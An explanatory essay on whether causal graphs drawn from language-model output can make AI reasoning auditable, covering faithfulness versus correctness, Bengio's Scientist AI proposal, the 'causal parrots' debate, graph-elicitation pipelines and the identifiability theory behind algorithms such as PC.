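# Can causal graphs drawn from language model output make machine reasoning auditable?

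## What a causal graph says and what an audit of reasoning needs

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from X to Y means that changing X directly changes Y. Epidemiologists and economists use these graphs to work out the effects of an intervention, which they can't do from correlations alone. Researchers have recently begun to draw causal graphs from the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An elicited graph is any causal graph drawn from what a language model writes. To make one, a program collects the causal claims in the model's text and assembles them into a graph. Some developers offer these graphs to overseers as a record of the model's reasoning that a person can check.

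Suppose a clinic asks a model whether putting its patients on a statin, a drug against high cholesterol, would raise or lower their risk of a heart attack. The model answers "lower" and adds a small graph:

- age → statin
- age → heart attack
- statin → cholesterol
- cholesterol → heart attack

If the arrows are right, an overseer has learned something about medicine from this graph. But nothing in the graph shows that the model used it to reach the answer "lower".

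### Reading the arrows

Doctors at this clinic prescribe statins more often to older patients, so an arrow runs directly from age to statin use, which makes age a parent of statin use. A path is any chain of arrows that connects two variables. On a directed path, all the arrows point the same way, as they do from statin use through cholesterol to heart attack. Cholesterol is a mediator on that path because the drug's effect passes through it. Age is a common cause of statin use and heart attack, so the two would be correlated even if statins had no effect on heart attacks.

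Heart attack is a collider because the arrows from age and cholesterol both point to it. Selecting patients by a collider can distort how its causes appear to be related. On a ward that admits only heart attack patients, the young ones will tend to have worse cholesterol than their prescriptions account for, because something other than age probably caused their attacks.

A missing arrow is also a claim. This graph has no arrow directly from statin to heart attack, which means that the drug protects the heart only through its effect on cholesterol. It also has no arrow from age to cholesterol. A cardiologist might dispute both omissions, but a reader who looks only at the arrows drawn will miss them.

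The graph matters most when observing and intervening give different answers. In an invented example, half the clinic's patients are over 65, and 80% of them take a statin, compared with 20% of the younger half. Over ten years, an older patient's risk of a heart attack is 20% without the drug and 15% with it, while a younger patient's is 4% without it and 3% with it. An observer would find heart attacks in 12.6% of statin users and 7.2% of other patients, so the drug would look dangerous because its users are mostly old.

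Intervening means setting a variable from outside, written do(statin = yes). If the clinic gave everyone the drug, age would no longer influence who takes it, so the arrow from age to statin disappears and the rest of the graph stays as it was. The risk is then an average over the whole clinic's ages:

P(heart attack | do(statin)) = Σ P(heart attack | statin, age) × P(age), summed over the age groups.

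That gives 9% if everyone takes the drug and 12% if no one does, so the sign of the difference has flipped. The graph also shows why it is a mistake to compare only patients of the same age and the same cholesterol. Cholesterol is the mediator, and holding it fixed blocks the only path by which the drug affects the heart, which makes the drug look useless.

### The graph of the world and the graph of the model

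The four arrows describe patients, so they form a world graph, a causal graph of things outside the model. An inference graph is a causal graph of how a model gets from its input to its answer. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a model reads a patient's description and picks migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The variable "headache" in its graph records whether the model treats the text as mentioning a headache and which of the three diseases the model takes it to support, not whether the patient has one. Arrows run from the text to such concepts and from the concepts to the prediction. Other researchers draw inference graphs whose variables are a network's internal parts, such as its neurons.

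A world graph can be right even if the model got its answer some other way. Medical writing often says that statins reduce heart attacks. A model could answer "lower" from that association alone and then write four plausible arrows to go with it. If we deleted the arrow from cholesterol to heart attack and asked again, the model might still answer "lower", even though the edited graph has no path from the drug to heart attack.

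A graph can also be wrong about medicine yet accurately show how the model reached its wrong answer. For example, a model might receive the clinic's raw figures, leave out age, draw an arrow from statin to heart attack that indicates harm, and follow it to the answer "raise". That graph would be useful to an overseer, because a cardiologist would notice that age was missing, and adding it would correct the answer.

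So an audit has to test an elicited graph in three ways, each with its own kind of evidence.

A graph is faithful if the model's answer depended on what the graph contains. This can be established only by experiments on the model, such as changing the graph and checking whether the answer changes too.

A causal graph is correct if its arrows match causal relations in the world. The evidence for this comes from clinical trials, measurements and expert knowledge. Even with plentiful observations, there may be an equivalence class of graphs that fit the data equally well.

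Checkability means that an overseer with ordinary time and knowledge could find an error if there were one. A graph of forty variables might be faithful and correct and still be too complex for its readers to check. Evidence of checkability comes from watching people use graphs.

Machine reasoning is auditable if an overseer's check would expose a mistake in it. A graph that played no part in producing the answer cannot support a claim that the reasoning is auditable, even if the graph is medically accurate.

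### Why overseers want explicit causal hypotheses

An overseer often has to judge an action before anyone takes it, and so needs a prediction about an intervention. Causal graphs are appealing here because they break the prediction into small claims that different experts can dispute one at a time, whereas a bare probability of harm shows no reasoning to dispute.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ambitious version of this idea called the Scientist AI, a system designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals. Its world model generates theories, each describing part of a causal graph whose variables are statements about the world. The world model gives more weight to theories that are shorter and fit the data better. Ten extra bits of description cut a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024. A neural network called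 the inference machine then answers questions by approximating the weighted average over all the theories. In the statin case, one theory might include an arrow from age to cholesterol and another omit it, and the answer would reflect both in proportion to their weight.

The Scientist AI is intended as a guardrail on other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate were too high. Averaging over theories makes this check safer. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, a system that relied solely on the other would allow the action.

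Bengio and colleagues make people's understanding of why the system produces its statements a core safety requirement. Yet they concede that the answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable", because it comes from the inference machine rather than from following the graph's arrows. They compare the system to a physicist who knows the equations of a flowing liquid but judges its movement by intuition. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations. The 2025 design would provide a readable world graph, but the inference graph stays inside a neural network, and faithfulness depends on how closely training has matched that network to the theories.

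A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), narrows the gap with a design that tries to build faithfulness in, whereas most work tests for it afterwards. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on the question, a Predictor gives each one a probability, and those probabilities feed directly into the final answer. A rationale that sounds good but does not support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency.

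The Predictor can also answer without using the Explainer. And Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may contain beliefs that no sentence expresses, which would never appear in an explanation. They reply that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which training is very unlikely to produce by accident. They may be right about the danger, but an auditor still couldn't read those beliefs.

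LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, calls the Scientist AI's predictions "transparent, auditable and verifiable" on its research page. The design supports this claim only for reasoning that the system can put into words, and only if training works as intended. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the later paper, is more careful and describes a formal case that rests on assumptions.

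Another objection concerns correctness. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that nobody can deduce the right causal model without either causal assumptions or actions, so a system barred from acting is at a permanent disadvantage. The point about causal inference is sound, but it weakens the proposal less than it seems to, because Bengio and colleagues have the system suggest informative experiments for people to carry out. Until the results are in, the system is supposed to spread its belief over the rival theories. It can also get causal knowledge from text in which other people report what their experiments found.

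### The "causal parrots" argument

That second source is central to the best-known case against reading causal understanding into a language model's output. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) starts from a theorem that observational data, without causal assumptions, cannot settle what an intervention would do. Language models train on text, take no measurements, and contain no explicit equations for causes and effects. They should therefore fail at causal questions, but they sometimes answer them correctly.

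The proposed explanation is that the training text already contains the answers. One can learn that altitude lowers temperature by collecting readings from many mountains and inferring the direction of the effect, or by reading it in Wikipedia. A model whose training text contains both the question and the statement needs only the correlation between them to answer.

Zečević and colleagues make this precise with a "meta structural causal model", a causal model whose variables are facts about another causal model. Their example is the finding that countries which eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.791. National wealth is a plausible common cause. The figures alone don't show whether getting people to eat more chocolate would produce more laureates. But if the data include a drawing of the causal graph, with no arrow from chocolate to laureates, a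 reader can see from the drawing that it would not. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error.

In the clinic example, the model answers "lower" because that is the answer in cardiology texts, and it takes the graph's arrows from the same texts. The answer and the graph are then both likely to be right, even though no causal computation connects them. The model will repeat false statements as readily as true ones.

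The conjecture is plausible but unproved. A proof would require identifying the meta model behind the training data and showing that causal facts are the best answers by the training objective, and Zečević and colleagues regard both as more or less infeasible. They tested only whether models give causal facts as answers. On 20 questions of the type "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha) 50% and Meta's OPT 20%. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 rose to 100%. OPT rose to 80%, largely by saying yes to nearly everything, and answering yes to every question would score 75%. Because the examples showed the models the pattern, the experimenters could not tell whether the models understood it or were imitating it.

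GPT-4, which they added later, scored 100% without examples, though they suspected that an earlier version of their paper was in its training data. It also correctly answered all six questions they built from invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". This smaller result is harder for them to dismiss, because GPT-4 could hardly have memorised facts about invented words. It may have learned from text the general rule that causes chain together, which is more than repeating a fact but much less than having a causal model of the world. Six questions are too few to settle this, and all four models tested are now generations old.

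Sceptics have since moved from the slogan to finer distinctions. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) separates "level-1" reasoning, which reuses causal knowledge from the training text, from human-like "level-2" reasoning, and proposes that most apparent successes belong to level 1. CausalProbe-2024 tests this with questions made from news too recent to have been memorised, and even the best models of the time did markedly worse on it, as *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that the patterns of cause and effect in ordinary language are often enough to mimic human causal reasoning, and that the imitation improves as models grow. A good imitation may be enough to get a correct answer about statins, but it does not help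 anyone find out where that answer came from.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the bluntest argument against causal discovery by language models. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph ties each variable only to its direct causes. In the sentence "Because it rained, the ground is wet, causing people to walk carefully," the model uses "rained" to predict the words about walking, although rain adds nothing once we know the ground is wet. This argument does not establish the title's claim, because a network that sees every earlier word can still learn to ignore some of them. Next-word training therefore neither guarantees nor rules out a causal structure.

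Wu and colleagues conclude from this that a language model should never be used to decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points, only to suggest where a statistical algorithm should look. Bengio and colleagues also hold that current language models do not sort their knowledge into well-specified causes and effects, and think they may be good at proposing hypotheses. Both groups would build a hybrid system in which a language model supplies causal guesses and a separate procedure evaluates them. Wu and colleagues require a statistical procedure run on data, whereas Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI uses another trained neural network. An overseer who wants to rely on the Scientist AI's graph therefore has to find out whether that network can be trusted as well.

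## How a causal graph is drawn from a model's text

The simplest way to get a causal graph from a language model is to ask about one pair of variables at a time. A researcher lists the variables and writes a line describing each. For every pair, a program asks the model the same multiple-choice question, which is whether changing A causes a change in B, changing B causes a change in A, or there is no causal relationship. The model is given the names and descriptions but no measurements. The program draws an arrow for either of the first two answers and no arrow for the third.

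Asking one question about each pair of n variables requires n(n − 1)/2 questions, so the number of questions grows with the square of the number of variables. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) collected graphs that medical experts had drawn. A graph of Alzheimer's disease has 11 variables, which requires 55 questions. A graph of the complications of COVID-19 has 63 variables, which requires 1,953.

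*Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that needs fewer queries because it asks about one variable at a time, in an order called breadth-first search. The program first asks the model which variables are not affected by any others on the list, and puts those in a queue. It then takes the variable at the front, asks the model to select everything that this variable causes, draws the arrows, and adds any newly named variables to the back of the queue. The graph is finished when the queue is empty. The program asks about each variable at most once, so a graph of n variables needs at most n + 1 queries. That is 12 for the Alzheimer's graph and 64 for the COVID-19 graph. A graph of 221 variables that links nerve injuries to pain needs at most 222 queries, compared with 24,310 to ask about every pair.

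The number of questions affects the graph's accuracy as well as the cost. The experts' COVID-19 graph has 138 arrows, so the right answer for the other 1,815 pairs is "no causal relationship". A model that wrongly reported a link in 5% of those pairs would add about 90 false arrows. *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) found that pair-by-pair questioning produces many surplus arrows.

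The program's question covers any effect, direct or indirect, but a reader is likely to take the resulting arrow as direct. If the program asks whether changing statin use changes the risk of a heart attack, the correct answer is yes, so the program draws an arrow from statin to heart attack. However, the drug works only through cholesterol, and the clinic's graph has no such arrow. Some newer prompts try to keep indirect effects from being drawn as arrows. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), the instructions for revising a graph tell the model to check that every arrow it adds is a direct cause.

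Breadth-first search has a different weakness, since its graph depends on the order of the questions. The whole search runs in one long chat, and each query repeats the arrows drawn so far, so later prompts include any early mistake. The program also rejects any arrow that would close a loop, because this kind of causal graph cannot contain one. Jiralerspong and colleagues added the check because GPT-4 often proposed such arrows.

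Suppose a model generates both the claim that stress causes poor sleep and the claim that poor sleep causes stress. If the search reaches stress first, the program draws an arrow from stress to poor sleep and discards the reverse arrow when the model generates it. If the search reaches poor sleep first, the program keeps only the arrow from poor sleep to stress. In both cases, the reader sees one arrow and can't tell from the graph that the model generated both.

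A causal graph can record how uncertain each link is. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), each model gives a probability that a link exists and a separate confidence in its direction. The program merges 18 responses, three from each of three models at each of two levels of prompt detail. A number attached to an arrow then shows how far the responses agreed, which the arrow alone doesn't show.

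Of the ways to elicit a causal graph from a model, direct questions most closely capture how it responds when asked about a causal link. They don't show whether the model uses that link to answer other questions.

### Sampling documents and running an algorithm

Direct questions require someone to choose the variables beforehand. Kameyama, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Elicitation from Large Language Models*, let a model write freely and recover both the variables and the arrows from the text. Their pipeline has five steps:

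1. A language model writes 100 analytical documents on one topic. The prompt tells it to keep in mind "what causes what".
2. A model goes through each document and lists its events as short phrases.
3. A program turns the phrases into vectors, lists of numbers that put phrases of similar meaning close together, and groups them into at most 30 clusters. A model reads the five phrases nearest the centre of each cluster and gives the cluster a name of ten words or fewer. The result is a "canonical event".
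4. The program builds a table with a row for each document and a column for each canonical event. A cell holds 1 if the document contains any phrase from that cluster and 0 if it doesn't. Columns that are all ones or all zeros drop out.
5. Three causal discovery algorithms run on the table. PC starts with a link between every pair of events and removes those that statistical tests find unnecessary once other events are taken into account. GES searches for the graph with the best score for fitting the table. LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise that does not follow a bell curve, and uses the shape of the noise to work out which way the arrows point.

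Their first topic was how President Trump's deal-making could affect Japan's economy after 2026. The table had 30 events, and the graph from PC reads like a policy briefing. In it, US technology controls lead to more local sourcing in American defence procurement, which leads to Japanese investment in the US car industry. Broad US tariffs lead to the same investment. Tighter origin rules in the North American trade agreement and export controls on China both lead to stricter "Buy American" rules. But one of the 30 events, "Monitor U.S. policy changes and economic actions through 2028", is advice from the end of a report, not an economic event. The graph places it downstream of export controls and of Japan's economic adjustments.

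GES and LiNGAM produced the same broad groupings but reversed some arrows. Kameyama and colleagues found these differences mainly among closely related US policy instruments and among five currency events, which include US complaints about currency manipulation, Japanese intervention to support the yen, and tariffs that weaken it. An economist would want to know which of these the model treats as causes and which as effects, but the answer depends on the algorithm, and the paper shows only the graph from PC.

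The second topic was the effect of American investment in AI on gold prices, with 20 events. PC linked export controls on AI chips, tensions in the Taiwan Strait and record gold purchases by central banks, but could not determine the direction of those links. The event at the centre of the graph combines US–China technology tensions with increased investment in gold. Arrows point to it from the Taiwan tensions, from an event about monitoring inflation-protected bonds and the dollar, and from AI investment's effect on the wider economy.

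That central event combines a supposed cause and its effect in one variable. Arrows only run between separate variables, so the graph can't show whether the model's output presents technology tensions as a cause of people buying gold.

Each row of the table is a document, so a link between two events means that a document mentioning one is more likely, or less likely, to mention the other, given the rest of its contents. Kameyama and colleagues acknowledge that edges "primarily reflect conditional co-occurrence" in the generated scenarios. They also note that PC's tests and LiNGAM's assumptions usually apply to continuous measurements, whereas their table holds only zeros and ones. Because every document was generated from the same prompt, the prompt can act as a hidden common cause.

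Step 2 records which events each document mentions but not how the document connects them, so a document in which export controls cause firms to move production would produce the same row as one in which the causation is reversed. Although the prompt asks the model for causes, the pipeline tries to reconstruct them from which events appear together. An event that all 100 documents mention has a column of ones and is dropped before the algorithms run, so the events the model mentions most consistently can't appear in the graph.

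### Harvesting causal sentences by the thousand

DEMOCRITUS, a system that computer scientist Sridhar Mahadevan built at Adobe Research and the University of Massachusetts, keeps the causal sentences themselves. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes how the program starts with a few root topics, such as macroeconomics, and has a model list subtopics, then subtopics of those, up to five levels down. For each topic, the model writes causal questions and short statements of the form "X causes Y" or "X leads to Y". A parser splits each sentence into a cause, a relation and an effect. Every distinct phrase becomes a variable, and every cause–effect pair becomes an arrow.

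One run turned 90,016 generated statements from nine domains into 54,514 concepts and 57,390 relations. An arrow in this graph means that the model generated at least one sentence expressing that relation. Mahadevan states that nobody has validated the arrows against data or experiments. A missing arrow between two variables carries no information, because the prompts request only causes, not cases where one thing leaves another unchanged. In a graph built from direct questions about causation, a missing arrow usually means that the answer was "no causal relationship".

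The graph is also poorly connected for its size. The biology portion of DEMOCRITUS has 36,720 variables and 21,621 arrows. Each arrow can join at most two pieces, so the biology graph must have at least 36,720 − 21,621 = 15,099 separate pieces, averaging fewer than three variables each. The largest contains 153. A chain of causes traced through this graph will therefore usually end after a step or two.

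Differences in wording probably explain much of this. In the economics run, for example, three sentences about gold end in the phrases "price of gold rises", "higher gold prices" and "gold accumulation and prices". DEMOCRITUS treats these as three variables, so three causes of higher gold prices lead to three separate nodes in the graph.

The published pictures look far more orderly because, before plotting, a neural network moves phrases closer together when arrows connect them. Mahadevan compares the economics plot made without this step to a "giant hairball". With it, the same sentences group into recognisable fields. Mahadevan warns that the network may arrange false claims just as neatly, making them look coherent. He proposes rerunning the system with different random seeds and planting false statements such as "exercising less improves cardiorespiratory fitness", but reports no results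 from either test.

### What a reader of the finished graph cannot see

Before an overseer sees a graph, a person or program has determined which variables it contains, which phrases count as the same variable, and which arrows to leave out.

When a graph is built from direct questions, the researcher picks the variables. If age is not on the clinic's list, the graph will omit age's effect on both statin use and heart attacks. Kameyama and colleagues let the model supply the events but set the maximum number of clusters themselves, and Mahadevan picks the root topics.

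In *CSQL*, a successor to DEMOCRITUS, it is harder to tell what came from the model and what came from its source. Mahadevan (2026) turned one newspaper article about the origins of upright walking into a database of 501 concepts. The system has a language model expand on the article's topics, so an arrow filed under the article may represent a claim that the journalist never made.

Mistakes in merging phrases do more damage, because merging too many or too few changes the arrows. CSQL standardizes capitals, spaces and punctuation, then merges two phrases only if they match. As a result, upright walking has separate arrows to "energy efficiency during locomotion in early hominins" and "energy efficiency during long-distance locomotion", and a reader who counts arrows will count nearly the same claim twice.

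Allein and Moens (2026), in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, use a looser rule. They give a model a cause and an effect, such as climate change and drought, and have it fill in the steps between. Their search program treats two phrases as the same event if they share enough characters in the same order. The score is twice the length of the longest such shared sequence divided by the combined length of the phrases, and the threshold is 0.85. They point out that this misses paraphrases such as "heavy rainfall" and "intense precipitation", which share only 6 characters in order out of a combined 35, for a score of 12/35, or 0.34. The formula can also merge opposites such as "increase in rainfall" and "decrease in rainfall", which have 20 characters each and share 18, for a score of 36/40, or 0.90. Comparing vectors that represent the phrases' meanings would catch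 the paraphrase, but Allein and Moens find that method too coarse to separate events that differ only in place or date.

Kameyama and colleagues compare meanings to decide what to merge. In their example, one document mentions reintroducing tariffs on major trading partners, another mentions maintaining or expanding tariffs, and a third mentions growing protectionism and trade friction. They suggest that all three may be "tariff tightening". Merging them is reasonable for many purposes, although trade friction can also come from subsidies or export bans.

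Such a merger can remove an arrow. Suppose a model writes 100 documents about Japanese carmakers. Some say the United States imposes car tariffs, others say it only threatens them, and none mentions both.

| The document mentions | Documents | Of these, mention new Japanese plants in the US |
|---|---|---|
| US imposes car tariffs | 40 | 36 |
| US threatens car tariffs | 40 | 4 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 |

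Treated as separate variables, imposed tariffs and threatened tariffs have strong and opposite links to new plants. Of the documents with imposed tariffs, 90% mention new plants, compared with 14 of the other 60 (23%). Of the documents with threatened tariffs, 10% mention new plants, compared with 46 of the other 60 (77%). A discovery algorithm would connect both events to new plants.

Now suppose the clustering step puts both phrases under "US car tariffs". That event appears in 80 documents, and 40 of them (50%) mention new plants, the same share as in the other 20 documents. The algorithm therefore has no reason to draw an arrow between the two events. An overseer would conclude that car tariffs and Japanese factories are unrelated in the model's output, when the documents contain two strong connections that cancel out. The list of phrases grouped under "US car tariffs" would reveal the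 mistake, but a picture of the graph doesn't include that list.

Prompts and filters can also remove arrows. The revision prompt in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* instructs the model to remove weakly justified arrows and to prefer a sparse graph to a complete one. A missing arrow may therefore reflect the request for a sparse graph rather than a judgement that two things are unrelated. CSQL applies a minimum-edge filter and lists of permitted and forbidden relation words. Its graph of the newspaper article has 65 arrows, which can connect at most 130 of the 501 concepts. At least 371 concepts therefore have no arrow, and the graph doesn't show why.

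Graphs drawn by people involve similar choices. Five experts each drew a version of the Alzheimer's graph, and Srivastava and colleagues note that these versions differed substantially. The final graph kept every arrow that at least two experts had drawn. But that rule is simple, and a reader who knows it can allow for its effect on the graph.

Mahadevan's later systems keep more of the record. CSQL stores 717 entries that link its 65 arrows to the smaller graphs and documents behind them, so a user can look up where an arrow came from. It also scores each smaller graph and ranks an arrow by the total score of the graphs that contain it. Mahadevan treats arrows with high totals, which recur in many high-scoring graphs, as more credible. That inference is weak because one language model can repeat the same mistake in every graph it helps to build.

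*PROMETHEUS* (Mahadevan, 2026) replaces the single merged graph with many small models, each tied to a context such as a species or a method of measurement. It records where the models disagree, along with the source passages. Given a request for ten recent studies on ocean warming and fish, the system gathered 11 documents and produced 199 models, including one on climate change and maternal health. Keeping the models separate avoids forcing different claims into one variable, but it leaves the reader with 199 models to inspect.

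### The case for an unvalidated "hypothesis map"

Kameyama and colleagues call their output a "hypothesis map" and do not claim it is true of the world. They want experts to inspect the candidate arrows, reject some and refine others. They think the same method could also summarise a large set of existing documents. Mahadevan makes a similar case for DEMOCRITUS, comparing it to the tools lawyers use to search evidence before a trial. A specialist can find mechanisms and common causes in DEMOCRITUS's graphs that they hadn't considered.

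Causal graphs may help most where nobody can run an experiment. Mahadevan's main example is the decline of the Indus Valley civilisation, which a published study links to a series of long droughts. A causal graph could set that account beside rival explanations, such as disease, regional conflict or a river that changed course, and show which of them share intermediate steps. Allein and Moens see a use in public argument, where people who say that one thing causes another usually leave out the steps between. Writing those steps down lets a fact-checker find the one that fails. Allein and Moens describe their graphs as "belief-based" pathways that may be incomplete or false.

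This case is a good one for generating ideas. A wrong suggestion wastes some of an expert's time, but finding a common cause that everyone had overlooked could change a study's conclusion. Kameyama and colleagues go a little further, saying that similar arguments in the economic literature make the mechanisms in their Japan graph more credible. That is weak support, because language models learn from the same kind of literature.

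An expert can benefit from a causal graph in which half the arrows are wrong, provided they test each one before relying on it, but that does not make the graph suitable for auditing an answer. An overseer who wants to know why a model gave a particular forecast for the yen needs the considerations that produced it. The Japan graph cannot supply them, because the model had finished writing all 100 documents before the graph existed.

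## Theory: what data can settle about a causal graph

An overseer who doubts an arrow in an elicited graph can try to check it against observational data. This can expose some wrong arrows, but others fit the data perfectly, and collecting more of the same data won't expose them.

Suppose a survey asks thousands of people whether they are stressed and whether they sleep badly. Out of every 1,000 people, the answers are:

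| | Sleep badly | Sleep well |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 400 | 100 |
| Not stressed | 100 | 400 |

Write X for stress and Y for bad sleep. Then P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2.

A survey could find that half the population is stressed, and that 80% of stressed people sleep badly, compared with 20% of everyone else. Stress would produce these results if it raised the risk of bad sleep from 20% to 80%. But in the same results, half the people sleep badly, and 80% of them are stressed, compared with 20% of good sleepers. The results would therefore be the same if bad sleep instead raised the risk of stress from 20% to 80%.

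The two graphs differ only in their predictions about interventions. If stress causes bad sleep, then P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.8, so making everyone stressed would leave 80% of them sleeping badly. If bad sleep causes stress, then P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5, because changing people's stress wouldn't affect their sleep. An employer can't learn from the survey whether lighter workloads would help staff sleep.

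### Equivalence classes

With three variables, data can settle the direction of some arrows. Suppose X and Y are each linked to Z but not to each other. The two links can form a chain (X → Z → Y or X ← Z ← Y), a fork (X ← Z → Y) or a collider (X → Z ← Y).

In the chains and the fork, X and Y are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of Z. In the collider, X and Y are independent overall but become correlated among cases with the same value of Z. We can therefore use data to distinguish the collider from the other three graphs, but not to distinguish those three from each other, so they form an equivalence class.

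Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes by computer. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, which fall into 11 classes:

| Links among the three variables | Graphs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 12 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |

The six graphs with all three links imply no independencies, so the data cannot distinguish them. In general, two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked.

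Gillispie and Perlman found that, for ten variables, a Markov equivalence class contains 3.7 graphs on average, and more than a quarter of classes contain just one. The largest class, in which every pair of variables is linked, contains 10! (3,628,800) graphs.

Data can settle most of the arrows in a larger graph and still leave a very large number of equivalents. *Reversible MCMC on Markov equivalence classes of sparse directed acyclic graphs* (2012) reports that when each variable has few links, data usually fix most of the arrows and leave only small parts unsettled. But the number of these parts grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, and each one multiplies the number of possible graphs. Twenty separate arrows of unknown direction give 2²⁰ graphs, or about a million. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) proves that for one family of sparse random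 graphs, the number of equivalents grows almost exponentially as links become rarer.

### The PC algorithm, step by step

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, tries to recover the equivalence class from independence tests. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, demonstrate it on a graph of four variables with the same shape as the following example. Rain and a lawn sprinkler on a timer both wet the ground, and people walk carefully when the ground is wet. Given daily records of all four, the program works as follows:

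1. It links every pair of variables, which makes six links.
2. It tests each pair for independence. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so it removes their link.
3. It repeats the tests while holding one other variable fixed. Among days with equally wet ground, rain has no connection with careful walking, and neither does the sprinkler. The program removes both links, so only the three links to wet ground remain.
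4. It looks for colliders. Rain and the sprinkler both have a link to wet ground but not to each other, and they were independent without holding wet ground fixed. In a chain or a fork they would have been correlated, so the program draws arrows from both to wet ground.
5. It works out which other directions follow. An arrow from careful walking to wet ground would make wet ground a collider between rain and careful walking. But holding wet ground fixed made those two independent, which is the opposite of what a collider does. The arrow must run from wet ground to careful walking.

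The program has now recovered the whole graph. Step 5 uses orientation propagation, in which known arrows determine the direction of others. It applies one of four rules that Christopher Meek published in 1995. Another of the rules directs a link one way when the other way would complete a loop. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) explains that three of the rules are enough when all the arrows come from data, and that the fourth is needed once outside knowledge supplies some of them.

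If we delete the sprinkler from the records, the program finds no collider, and both remaining links stay undirected. A graph in which careful walking wets the ground and wet ground causes rain then fits the data as well as the true graph. We can rule it out only with everyday knowledge that isn't in the records.

PC reaches the right equivalence class, given enough data, under these assumptions:

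- The causal graph has no loops.
- No hidden common cause influences two of the measured variables.
- Once a variable's direct causes are fixed, it is independent of everything it doesn't affect.
- Every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure, not from effects that happen to cancel out.
- The cases are independent draws from the same population, and the independence tests become reliable as the data grow.

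The guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited data. Glymour and colleagues point out that for a real sample, it generally provides neither an error probability nor a confidence interval for the graph. One wrong test result can also prevent a method from recovering the graph. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Li and Russo (2026) simulate data in which education and race both influence occupation, and occupation and education influence income. The tests wrongly indicate that education and race are independent among people with the same occupation. A version of PC that relies on this result fails to recover the graph. Li and Russo's program recovers it by discarding the least credible results until the rest are consistent.

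### When effects cancel out

The no-cancellation assumption can fail even if every test is correct. Suppose each weekly hour of exercise directly takes 0.3 kg off a person's weight. It also makes the person hungrier, so they eat an extra 100 calories a day, which adds 0.3 kg. The total effect is −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, and exercise and weight are uncorrelated.

The coincidence causes PC to make two errors. In step 2, it removes the link between exercise and weight, although exercise directly affects weight. In step 4, it finds that exercise and weight are each linked to eating, and that they were independent when eating was not held fixed. It therefore treats eating as a collider and draws an arrow from weight to eating, when the true arrow runs from eating to weight.

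Effects rarely cancel exactly by chance, but near cancellation can be enough to hide them. If hunger added 0.28 kg instead, the total effect would be −0.02 kg, which would probably be too small to detect in a study of a few hundred people. Some systems also cancel effects by design. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, so indoor temperature has almost no correlation with outdoor temperature, even though heat passes through the walls.

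### What breaks the tie

An experiment is the most direct way to choose between equivalent graphs. If researchers reduce stress in a random half of the people surveyed and that half then sleeps better than the rest, a graph with only an arrow from bad sleep to stress cannot be right. But the number of experiments needed to settle an entire graph can grow with the number of variables.

Another way is to compare settings where the causes work in the same way but the amount of variation differs. Suppose each extra point on a stress scale makes people lose one hour of sleep a week, in both a calm town and a turbulent one. Stress has a variance of 1 in the calm town and 4 in the turbulent one, while the other influences on sleep have a variance of 1 in the calm town and 2 in the turbulent one. A regression of lost sleep on stress has a slope of 1 in both towns. A regression of stress on lost sleep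 has a slope of 1/(1+1) = 0.5 in the calm town and 4/(4+2) = 0.67 in the turbulent one. If lost sleep caused stress in the same way in both towns, the second regression would have the same slope in both.

Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proves that data from three settings are enough to identify an entire causal graph of any size, even if the causal relations are nonlinear. The causal mechanisms must be the same in all three settings, while the size of each variable's random noise must change. The proof also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that there are no hidden common causes.

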